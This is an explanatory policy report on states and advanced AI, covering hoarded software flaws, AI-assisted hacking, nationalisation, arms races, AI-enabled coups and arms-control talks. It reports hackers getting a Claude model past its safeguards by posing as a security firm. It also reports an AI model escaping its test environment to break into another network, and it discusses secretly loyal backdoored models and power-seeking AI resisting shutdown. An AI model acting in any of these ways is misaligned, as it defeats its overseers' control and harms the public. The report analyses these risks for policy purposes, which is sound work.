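A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then obtained the tool. When the NSA learned of the theft, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017, but officials did not tell the outside world how serious the flaw was, according to Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*. The Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, attackers built it into WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry infected more than 300,000 computers, as SC Magazine's *Global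 outcry following NSA's handling of hacking tool which led to WannaCry* reported, and English hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. In June, Russian military hackers used the same tool in NotPetya, an attack that spread from Ukraine and cost companies around the world billions of dollars.

WannaCry's victims had not installed the patch, which was two months old when the attack began, so disclosure alone does not protect people. But an earlier warning would have given them years to update instead of weeks.

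EternalBlue may never have received a proper review. Schneier on Security's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* infers from the "more than five years" that the NSA found the flaw after the review process began in 2010. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zetter that between 2010 and 2013 other agencies did not follow the process and the NSA reviewed its own discoveries. If both are right, only the NSA, which wanted to use the flaw, considered it at first.

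### How many flaws the government keeps

The only official count of disclosed flaws is in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, including ten it had decided in earlier years to keep secret. It does not know how many the makers then patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. The appendix does not give the number of flaws kept secret.

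Officials used to say that they disclosed more than 90 percent of the flaws they reviewed. If that was true of new flaws in 2023, when they disclosed 29, they kept about three. At that rate, they would have needed over three years to accumulate the ten old flaws they released, which is possible, particularly if the agencies found more in earlier years. The percentage is a poor guide to danger because it excludes flaws that skip the review and counts all others equally, even though one flaw like EternalBlue can do more harm than dozens of minor ones.

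### How AI affects the choice

A secret flaw loses its value once somebody else finds it. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, studied one collection of zero-days in 2017 and found that they typically lasted about seven years. Outsiders found and disclosed roughly 5.7 percent of them in a year. At that rate, outsiders have about a 25 percent chance (1 − 0.943^5) of exposing a given flaw within five years. This figure excludes rivals who find a flaw and keep it secret, so the real risk is higher.

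AI will probably raise the risk further. Mythos found flaws that had survived for 27 years in code that experts thought was secure, according to ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* predicts that both attackers and defenders will automate the search for such flaws. If the yearly risk rose to 25 percent, an illustrative figure, the five-year risk would be 76 percent.

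This gives an agency a reason to disclose more flaws, because keeping a flaw secret gives it an advantage for less time. But the agency could use each flaw sooner and easily find a replacement. Jason Healey, a former government cybersecurity strategist, told Zetter that he could easily imagine the Trump administration making secrecy the default. A yearly review would be far too slow for flaws that rivals might find within weeks, and a board used to dozens of cases could face thousands.

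Some flaws will stay open whatever the board decides, because telling the maker about a flaw achieves little if nobody will write the patch. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) presents an article that warns about old systems whose makers no longer support them.

### State hackers who use commercial models

States can also get help with hacking by opening an account with an AI firm. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft said they had closed accounts belonging to five groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups had mostly used the models for ordinary work such as translation, research and fixing code.

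In November 2025 Anthropic reported a more serious case. It said that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The model did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work. The hackers had got round its training by pretending to work for a security company that was testing its clients' defences. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its results. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) adds that suspected Chinese hackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country in August 2026. Booz Allen, which sells cyber services to the American government, recommends that the government speed up work on both attack and defence.

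The laboratories' reports are useful but one-sided. A firm can detect misuse only on its own servers, and it chooses which cases to publish. Hackers who download an open-weight model, whose files anyone can copy and run, leave no record with the firm that built it. The reports also leave out American agencies, and Anthropic cannot see how those agencies use Claude Gov.

### Government access to the strongest cyber models

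In April 2026 the NSA had Mythos, but CISA, the agency that protects American civilian networks and helps to secure banks and power plants, did not (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). CISA got the model in June but still had no clear guidance from the White House, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). The White House had also rejected a plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies. Officials worried about the security risk and that Anthropic had too little computing power, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic later expanded the programme to about 150 organisations.

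The NSA wanted Mythos for defence as well as attack. That same month, Senator Mark Warner said the agency's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites an official who said that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was an authorised test of internal networks. By August, officials had told The New York Times that the NSA was using Mythos to test American military defences and assessing how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

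The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), issued on 2 June, created a voluntary scheme under which firms can give the government their most cyber-capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The NSA's director uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), objects that a firm can decline to hand over a model but cannot see or contest the test used to decide whether it qualifies.

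The order also sets up a clearinghouse, which the NSA will help run, to find software flaws and coordinate patches. The agency will therefore help repair software that it may also want to break into. The order allows for "appropriate" requirements on how the government uses the models it receives early, but does not specify whether these rule out searching for flaws to exploit. It also does not mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. A simple rule would require the NSA to report any flaw it finds with an early-access model to the software's maker.

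In August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) explains that "access" could mean using a firm's own service, running a copy on government computers or testing classified networks. Of these, a firm can cut off only its own service. The best-known interruption so far, however, came in June, when the Trump administration's export controls forced Anthropic to pull back Mythos 5 and parts of the NSA lost access to it.

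### Biological defence that resembles a weapons programme

No major state openly seeks biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans them, but it has no inspectors and permits work on germs for protective or other peaceful purposes. To make a vaccine against a possible weapon, scientists may have to grow the germ and study how it spreads, and a weapons programme would start with much of the same work. The difference is what the scientists intend to do next, which a foreign government cannot see.

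Secret biological weapons research can feed a security dilemma. President Nixon ended the American weapons programme in 1969, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Ken Alibek, one of the Soviet programme's leaders, later wrote that he had believed the Americans still had a programme too until he visited their sites in 1991. In 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory to see how easily terrorists could build one. Officials called both projects defensive, though they would probably not have accepted that explanation from Moscow.

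AI could make it even harder to judge whether biological research is meant for defence or for weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic put extra safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic training to make biological weapons. Defence scientists may need a version without those safeguards, much as the CDC needed a model that refused less. But a rival that learned of a secret, unrestricted biology model could not tell whether it was for vaccines or weapons.

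Vaccine companies do similar research and cause less alarm, partly because they publish and sell the results. An army can copy some of that openness by declaring its sites and aims and inviting foreign scientists to visit. Publishing every result would be too risky, because a finding that reassures a rival government might also help a terrorist.

### Which of these risks are military

Commercial firms also build the dangerous capabilities that states want, sometimes without meaning to, because a model that gets better at writing code also gets better at finding faults in it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4-Cyber specifically for defence, according to the Miami Herald, but defenders and attackers start by looking for the same flaws. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* notes that a researcher has already found new flaws with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Criminals benefit too. Resilient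 Cyber reports that Google found attackers who had used AI to discover and exploit an unknown flaw, and it does not link them to a state. Booz Allen writes that in July 2026 an AI model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's network, with no army involved.

The incentive to leave a software flaw open is much more distinctive. A company that finds a flaw in its own product nearly always gains by fixing it, while an intelligence agency may gain by leaving it open. Criminals and firms that sell exploits to governments may also gain, but only the agency has a duty to protect the people it leaves exposed.

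### Are leaks likelier from a state or a firm?

Nobody has a reliable count of thefts from states or firms, and both have reasons to hide them. The CIA lost a large collection of hacking tools despite its vetted staff and isolated networks, and WikiLeaks published them in 2017. Firms have more outside users and partners. Unauthorised users reached Mythos through a contractor, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). Some leaks come from private companies that work for states. In 2025 a former manager at a unit of the American defence company L3Harris pleaded guilty to selling exploits to a Russian broker.

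Whether a dangerous capability is more likely to leak from a firm or a state probably depends on what the thief wants. A frontier model is more likely to leak from the firm that built it, because more people there handle it, although each copy that a government runs adds another place to steal it from. Finished exploits are more likely to leak from states and their contractors, because they hold most of the valuable ones. An exploit is also harder to contain. The NSA could not take EternalBlue back after it leaked, whereas Anthropic can close an account that somebody has misused.

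Secrecy can make a state's leaks more harmful even if they are rarer. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military's role until 1992. When a software exploit leaks, a prompt warning lets people install a patch. The American process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws requires an urgent review when the government learns that someone else is using a flaw it has kept secret. It would be safer to require the review as soon as an agency learns that someone has stolen the exploit.

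## Government control of the most advanced AI

Private firms run the leading American AI projects, and the government buys from them, tests their models and sometimes restricts them. Some people want the government to run the leading project itself. The government would then control both the military and the strongest AI, which could be used for hacking and weapons research.

### Proposals for a state project

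The best-known proposal came in 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as the best humans. The Manhattan Project secretly built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The commission's plan was less drastic, because private firms would still have done most of the work. AI, cloud and data-centre companies would have received long government contracts and top priority for supplies.

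Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had gone further that June in an essay, *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps as a joint venture with AI laboratories and cloud companies, which he welcomed. He thought no start-up could keep its secrets from Chinese spies, and that none should control superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The United States would use its lead to make the technology safe, then offer a share of the benefits to other countries that accepted its rules.

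In 2026 much of the debate turned to ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies, according to the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. President Trump talked about taking stakes on the public's behalf. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that leading AI firms each give 5 percent of their shares to American public funds. OpenAI's 5 percent would be worth about $42.6 billion, according to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), which describes the plan as Trump demanding a cut in return for leaving the companies alone.

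Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* makes a left-wing case for nationalization, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not own. Ackerman's follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), rejects rescuing the owners with public money.

These plans would give the government very different amounts of power. An owner of 5 percent collects dividends but cannot decide what a firm trains. But the government can gain some control without buying much. In 2025 it took a single "golden share" in US Steel, which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the company's headquarters.

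### What governments have done so far

No government is known to have taken over a leading AI company by early December 2026. The closest thing the United States has to a national AI project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 with an order that compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. It links the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data so researchers can use AI with them. AI firms take part as partners, and the mission is not meant to replace their best models.

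The government has gained more control through separate measures. It has used export controls to make Anthropic pull back a model, threatened to compel the company to supply another, and arranged early access to the most capable hacking models. The Pentagon has also requested money for computing centres, many of which the government would own. R Street calls government stakes and profit-sharing deals "soft" nationalisation, as opposed to outright ownership.

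A gradual government takeover might bring some of the dangers of a state project without the main benefit Aschenbrenner hoped for. Officials could decide who gets a model and how the army uses it, while firms kept competing with each other and guarding their own secrets.

### Would a state project be safer?

Security is the most practical argument for a state project. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a five-level security scale whose top level means holding off a determined attack by a powerful state. AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3, and a few months of quick fixes would not get them to level 4. A government could vet everyone involved and move the work to guarded sites.

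A state project would probably protect a model's files better than a firm does, but the government could not count on keeping them from China. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Manhattan Project's Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. American agencies have since lost some of their best hacking tools.

A single project could also end the race between American firms. Nobody would need to release a model early to beat a competitor, and the country could use part of its lead to work on safety. Government scientists can be very careful when they have reason to be. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites the Manhattan Project, where scientists feared that the first bomb might ignite the atmosphere and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million.

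A state that starts a project to beat a rival may not stop when the rival drops out. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the Manhattan Project continued. A merger of American firms could also alarm China and turn a commercial race into a military one. In the model of racing by Armstrong and colleagues, fewer teams lower the risk but greater enmity raises it, so the merger could raise or lower the risk overall.

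The third argument is that voters can remove a government but not the head of a company. This argument would be stronger if voters, or at least their representatives, knew what the project was doing. Most members of Congress who voted to fund the Manhattan Project did not know what the money was for. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945, less than four months before the bombing of Hiroshima.

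R Street objects that officials would have to choose which firms and technical ideas to support, and it thinks competition does this better. It prefers broad taxes and general regulations. More important for safety, competition can expose disputes to outside scrutiny. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the public found out and two courts examined the dispute. If a state laboratory had the only frontier model, an engineer with the same objection might raise it only in a classified memo that nobody outside the project would read.

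### Would the winner dominate everyone else?

Many supporters of a state project assume that the first country with AGI would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to control all the others. If they are wrong, there is much less reason to hurry.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single advance in AI would be enough for one country to dominate another. They imagine AI progress as a series of levels, where a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leading country would therefore need a long lead, which a rival could shorten by stealing the leader's model or training its own on that model's answers. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly designs better AI, might still produce a long lead. But the faster it went, the more likely the leading country would be to lose control of its own systems and so fail to dominate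 its rivals.

The essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) differ on how dangerous the race is. James Fearon argues that even AGI would not let a country safely attack a well-prepared nuclear power. Nobody could rehearse a strike on every missile at once, and the defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random or find other ways to deliver them. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that this may not help if leaders don't believe it, because a country that expects to lose its deterrent could act on that fear.

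*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), gives the example of AI making research on detecting submarines ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at its previous pace, and the newest American nuclear submarines would face sensors that nobody expected until long after the submarines had retired. The speedup is hypothetical, and none of the security experts interviewed for the paper felt confident predicting how AI would change relations between states.

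### Why a rival might attack first

A state project could lead to a preventive attack, meaning an attack on a country that is not yet a threat but may become one. Suppose that country A announces a project to build superintelligence:

1. Country B concludes that A will soon be strong enough to dictate terms to it.
2. A promises not to do so. B cannot rely on the promise, because once A has the technology nothing will force A, or A's next government, to keep it.
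3. B sees that it can stop the project today but may be unable to in two years.
4. B decides to attack while it can, even though it would have preferred peace.

This scenario does not require either side to be aggressive or mistaken about the technology. If A expects the attack, it may strike first or hide the project, and hiding it would frighten B more.

Suppose an attack would certainly stop A's project. Attacking would then make sense for B only if the resulting harm to B were less than the harm of domination multiplied by the chance that the project would lead to it. If B's officials put that chance at 10 percent, domination would have to be more than ten times as bad for B as the consequences of the attack. A missile strike on a nuclear power would almost never meet this condition, because retaliation could destroy B. Secretly ruining a training run might easily meet it, so sabotage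 is much more likely to be B's first step.

One historical precedent is somewhat reassuring. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to start a nuclear war over something that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

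A private project could provoke the same attack. A Chinese planner who feared American superintelligence would have little reason to spare a data centre just because it was privately owned. But a government project with the declared aim of beating China would remove any doubt about the AI's purpose, and an attack on it would more clearly be an attack on the United States.

### Deterrence by sabotage

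Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they think satellites would easily spot the site, many of the best researchers would have to be Chinese citizens, and China would respond before the United States finished.

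Their alternative uses the threat of sabotage to stop anyone from trying. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction. Any state that made a bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to disable the project, so it would not start. States could respond in stages:

1. They spy on the project's staff and computers.
2. They secretly damage it, for example by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
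3. They openly attack data centres or power plants with cyber weapons.
4. They bomb the data centres.
5. They threaten or attack targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a standoff like this already exists, because large data centres are so hard to defend. Burying one could make construction take three to five times as long, and insiders and hackers could still get in. But they also think states would have to maintain the standoff by making clear what they would do at each stage of escalation, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals inspect them so that nobody attacks one that only runs a chatbot.

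The proposal is attractive on safety grounds because it gives a state a reason not to race even if it distrusts every other state, and it may allow more time for alignment research.

Applying deterrence to AI also has serious weaknesses. Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, since everyone can tell whether a city has been hit, but AI capabilities improve gradually, and a chatbot company may use the same chips and methods as a superintelligence project. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that defining thresholds for AI is difficult and has no purely technical answer.

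Secret sabotage makes this worse. Training runs often go wrong on their own, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as useful cover for a saboteur. But a state that never learns of an attack isn't deterred by it, and a state whose run fails because of an ordinary bug may blame a rival. Mueller points out that threatening retaliation is hard when nobody can prove who attacked. Sabotage might also leave a model working but less reliable, a poor result if the aim was to prevent an accident.

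Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see two further problems with deterrence. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do the same work without giant data centres, so there will be fewer large targets to bomb. AI may also become so good at fixing security flaws that cyberattacks stop working. A state would then have to either accept a rival's project or fire missiles at it, and it might mistake an ordinary data centre for a secret laboratory. They still think deterrence deserves study, because an all-out race could also lead to nuclear war and they cannot tell which is more dangerous.

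MAIM seems more convincing as a warning about what a state project might provoke than as a plan for long-term peace. Even its supporters rely on inspections and shared understandings, and rivals who could agree on those might be able to agree on limits directly.

### Is racing in a country's own interest?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept for the sake of argument that countries care only about themselves. They describe a game in which two countries each choose to race or hold back. The table gives one country's payoff at three stages of their argument, and a higher number is better.

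| Outcome | The case for racing | Adding the dangers of a race | Doubting that victory is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the first set of payoffs, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The second set makes the outcome worse when both countries race, because haste raises the risk of misaligned AI, misuse and war. The third lowers the reward for winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

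This is true only in a narrow sense. In the last column, a country whose rival holds back gets 3 whether it races or holds back, but if the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race.

The argument needs another step, which they also supply: a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. Say the rival races with probability p if the country races, and with probability q if it holds back. Racing is then worth 3 − 2p on average and holding back is worth 3 − 3q, so holding back is better when

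q < 2p/3.

Restraint has to make the rival more than a third less likely to race, for example by lowering the chance from 90 percent to below 60 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against taking the exact payoffs seriously, and different payoffs would give a different threshold. Still, the calculation shows that whether restraint is the better choice for the United States depends heavily on whether it would influence China. Sanctions on a country that races could also help by lowering the payoff for racing alone.

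### The "triple risk" argument

In October 2026, the same two philosophers and Matthew Rendall applied this reasoning to the United States and China. They argue that if the United States races to superintelligence, China might win, the race might cause a war, or humans might lose control of the AI. They also argue that China does not yet appear to be racing, so the United States should avoid provoking it and put safety first.

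The first risk is not by itself a reason against racing, because a country can also lose by holding back, and would probably lose sooner to a determined rival. Racing makes defeat more likely only if it provokes a rival that would otherwise have gone slowly, and that rival then overtakes. The first part of the argument therefore depends on the claim about China.

To support that claim, Rendall and colleagues cite the absence of nuclear-style secrecy and of public Chinese statements about beating America to superintelligence. They note that much of the talk about a race comes from American technology companies, which benefit from such talk. This is reasonable evidence about China's public policy, but it does not rule out a secret programme. It may also go out of date quickly, since they say China might start racing if it came to believe that the United States already was.

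They themselves give several of the reasons to doubt the second risk, a preventive attack. They argue more broadly that a race would make every crisis more dangerous, because each side would be less sure how strong the other was and more afraid that the balance of power was about to shift. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would be especially hard to contain.

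The third risk, that AI would pursue the wrong goals, is the strongest part of the argument because it would threaten the winner too. Such an AI could harm people without being hostile, for example by taking resources they need, and it would have a reason to resist being switched off. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, 40 percent of researchers thought there was at least a 50 percent chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Although the survey measures opinion, its result is enough to justify a delay for safety work.

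Firms that race each other can lose control of a model just as easily as a government can, and they might continue even if Washington and Beijing both held back. A government could also own a project and run it slowly. The triple risk argument is therefore a good reason not to give a state project the goal of beating China, but a weaker reason to oppose state control itself.

Rendall and colleagues also suggest that a country that learned how to keep advanced AI under control could publish the method without needing a treaty, since a rival's runaway AI would endanger that country too. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The main difficulty is that a method for making AI obey could also help a rival build better weapons.

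### Seizing power at home

On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Legislators got into the building and voted within hours to end martial law. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the legislators out and that he had not done so.

People who seize power usually need many others to help, including soldiers, police officers and clerks. Any of them can refuse, delay or tell a journalist. AI could remove this protection gradually. An army would first replace some soldiers and analysts with AI because it was cheaper or faster. Its engineers would train the systems to obey, because commanders want weapons that follow orders without dispute during a battle. If a leader later gave an illegal order, there might be few people left to refuse it. Soldiers decide individually whether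 to obey, but thousands of copies of one model would probably all obey or all refuse.

In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought examine how a small group might use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. They identify three sources of danger.

| Danger | What could happen | Proposed safeguards |
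|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | A leader gives illegal orders to AI officials or weapons, and they obey | Train AI to refuse to help with a coup; let no one person command enough military AI to stage one |
| Secret loyalty | An insider trains a model to behave normally but serve that insider when it matters | Have independent teams inspect the model, its training data and the code |
| Exclusive access | A small group plans or hacks with AI far better than anyone else's | Share the capabilities with several independent bodies |

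These dangers could lead to a sudden military coup. An elected leader could also use AI to gain power gradually, by replacing independent civil servants, watching opponents and finding legal ways around the courts. Secret loyalties could be especially persistent, because a model that helped build its successor might build the same loyalty into it.

No one has attempted a coup of this kind, and today's armies still depend on people for almost everything. Even a heavily automated army would need technicians and fuel, and strikes or mass protests might stop a takeover that used it. But plotters do not need to automate the whole army. A few battalions have sometimes been enough in past coups because other units stayed in their barracks.

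A state project would make all three dangers worse. It would combine the best AI with the power to give orders to the army, and its secrecy would make an AI's hidden loyalty harder to find. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise governments not to centralise AI development unless they must do so to reduce other risks, and to include protections against a coup in any plan to centralise it. They also want armies to buy AI from more than one supplier.

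Training AI to refuse illegal orders is compatible with the Pentagon's demand for models that do what it asks, because an "any lawful use" clause covers only lawful uses. The harder problem is deciding what is lawful during a crisis. South Korea's President Yoon insisted that he had acted within his powers when he declared martial law, and the Constitutional Court took four months to remove him. A model could not wait that long for a ruling, and few people would want it to settle a constitutional dispute by itself.

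Giving a military AI simple rules would be safer than relying on its general legal judgment. It could refuse to act against legislators or judges, or require approval from several separate authorities before acting inside its own country. Similarly, no single officer in a nuclear missile crew can launch alone. The rules would also need protection from the leader they were meant to restrain, so no one person should be able to order the engineers to remove them.

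### What a private firm could do

The head of an AI company could also try to seize power. A president already has command of the armed forces and a claim to obedience, while the head of a company would need another way to gain force, such as building a secret loyalty into models that the military then used. But a company's leaders may understand the models far better than any official, and they might need only a few trusted engineers to change a model. Government inspectors would be a useful check on these leaders, provided the inspectors did not work for the person who commanded the army.

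Dividing control of the most advanced AI among several firms and public bodies would make a takeover by any one of them harder. However, they would still compete, and so face the pressure to cut safety work that a single project is supposed to remove. Safety rules that apply to all developers could ease that pressure while keeping control divided, which makes them a better first step than nationalisation.

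## Agreements between states on military AI

Most laws for AI companies do not cover militaries, and no authority above states can impose rules on them, so international limits on military AI apply only to states that accept them. A state can join a treaty, which is legally binding, or endorse a declaration, which it can abandon without breaking any law. The general law of war covers weapons that use AI, but as of early December 2026 states had not agreed on a treaty specifically about them.

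### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

States have come closest to a treaty on military AI under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which dates from 1980 and has 128 members. The members add a protocol for each kind of weapon they want to restrict, such as mines or incendiary bombs. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army regularly used them, and campaigners hope for a similar protocol on autonomous weapons. The members have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

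In 2023 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave a group of experts three years to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. By September 2025 some states thought the draft was good enough to negotiate from. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists three observers and 39 members, including France, Germany and Pakistan, that supported this position. The British campaign group Article 36 welcomed the statement in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* but warned that Russia or the United States would probably veto negotiations.

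The experts finished in September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries had accepted the result. Their chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, summarised it a week later at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text:

- describes what makes a weapon a lethal autonomous weapon
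- confirms that the law of war applies to these weapons
- calls for human judgment and control, so that their use complies with that law
- lists ways to reduce risk from development to use
- covers responsibility and accountability

The text is not binding, and its requirement for control is loose. Italy's delegate noted that control may be direct or indirect, so a commander who chooses an area and a time limit might meet the requirement without seeing the targets. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded major changes at the last minute. France named several subjects that still needed work, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change the terms of its own mission. These gaps are especially serious for AI because an army may modify its software every few weeks.

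### The review conference of November 2026

The members met from 16 November to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. According to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), about 100 states supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

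*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies reported the same outcome.

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening the central words were all in square brackets, which mark disputed text. One suggested replacement for "negotiate" was "consider and formulate".
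3. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, delegates were looking at a plan to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer had to be binding.
4. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. both had gone, and the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

*UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked the same conference for "clear prohibitions and restrictions". A state that agrees to "negotiate" a protocol accepts that the result should be law. With the word "elaborate" instead, the members can now spend two years on a document that turns out to be a set of guidelines.

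The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and also a glass "half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). There is some reason for optimism, since Russia and the United States accepted a common description of these weapons in September, after the talks had failed for a decade to produce one. But both countries can still veto whatever the members produce by 2028.

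### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution, but its resolutions on weapons are recommendations. The votes on them show how many governments want rules. The table lists three votes on autonomous weapons.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
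| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

The First Committee of the UN General Assembly handles disarmament and votes before the full Assembly does. Human Rights Watch published the 2023 and 2024 figures, and the 2025 figures come from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Stop Killer Robots counted 163 states in favour in 2026.

In the 2023 committee vote, Russia and India voted against, while China, Israel, Iran and Turkey abstained, according to Computer Weekly. Several of these countries build the weapons in question, which makes the majorities less impressive. The resolutions also committed supporters to very little. The 2025 resolution, for example, called on the CCW to finish its draft "with a view to future negotiations".

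A separate series of resolutions deals with military AI in general. The 2025 resolution urges states to address its opportunities and risks, and set up three days of talks in Geneva in 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, the sponsors told the committee that they did not "presume a fixed endpoint". The United States voted against the resolution after supporting a similar text in 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American position changed because of a change of president, although the resolution required almost nothing of states.

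### Summits and declarations

Outside the UN, some governments have tried to agree on good practice. Since 2023 they have held summits on "responsible AI in the military domain", and the United States has promoted its own declaration. None of the resulting documents is binding.

| Document | Who endorsed it | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Use military AI responsibly and keep discussing it |
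| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 states, but not China or Russia | Legal reviews, testing, staff training, and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States but not China | Human responsibility, risk assessment, human control over nuclear decisions |
| Declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states present, without the United States or China | Human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing |

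The American declaration is the most practical of the four because an army could use it as a checklist. The United States needed to change little to follow it, since its own policy already required most of the measures. It could be a real improvement for an army with no such policy. But the states that endorse it do not have to report their progress, and nobody checks whether they have changed anything.

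Great-power support has fallen with each summit. China signed only in The Hague, and the United States stayed out in A Coruña.

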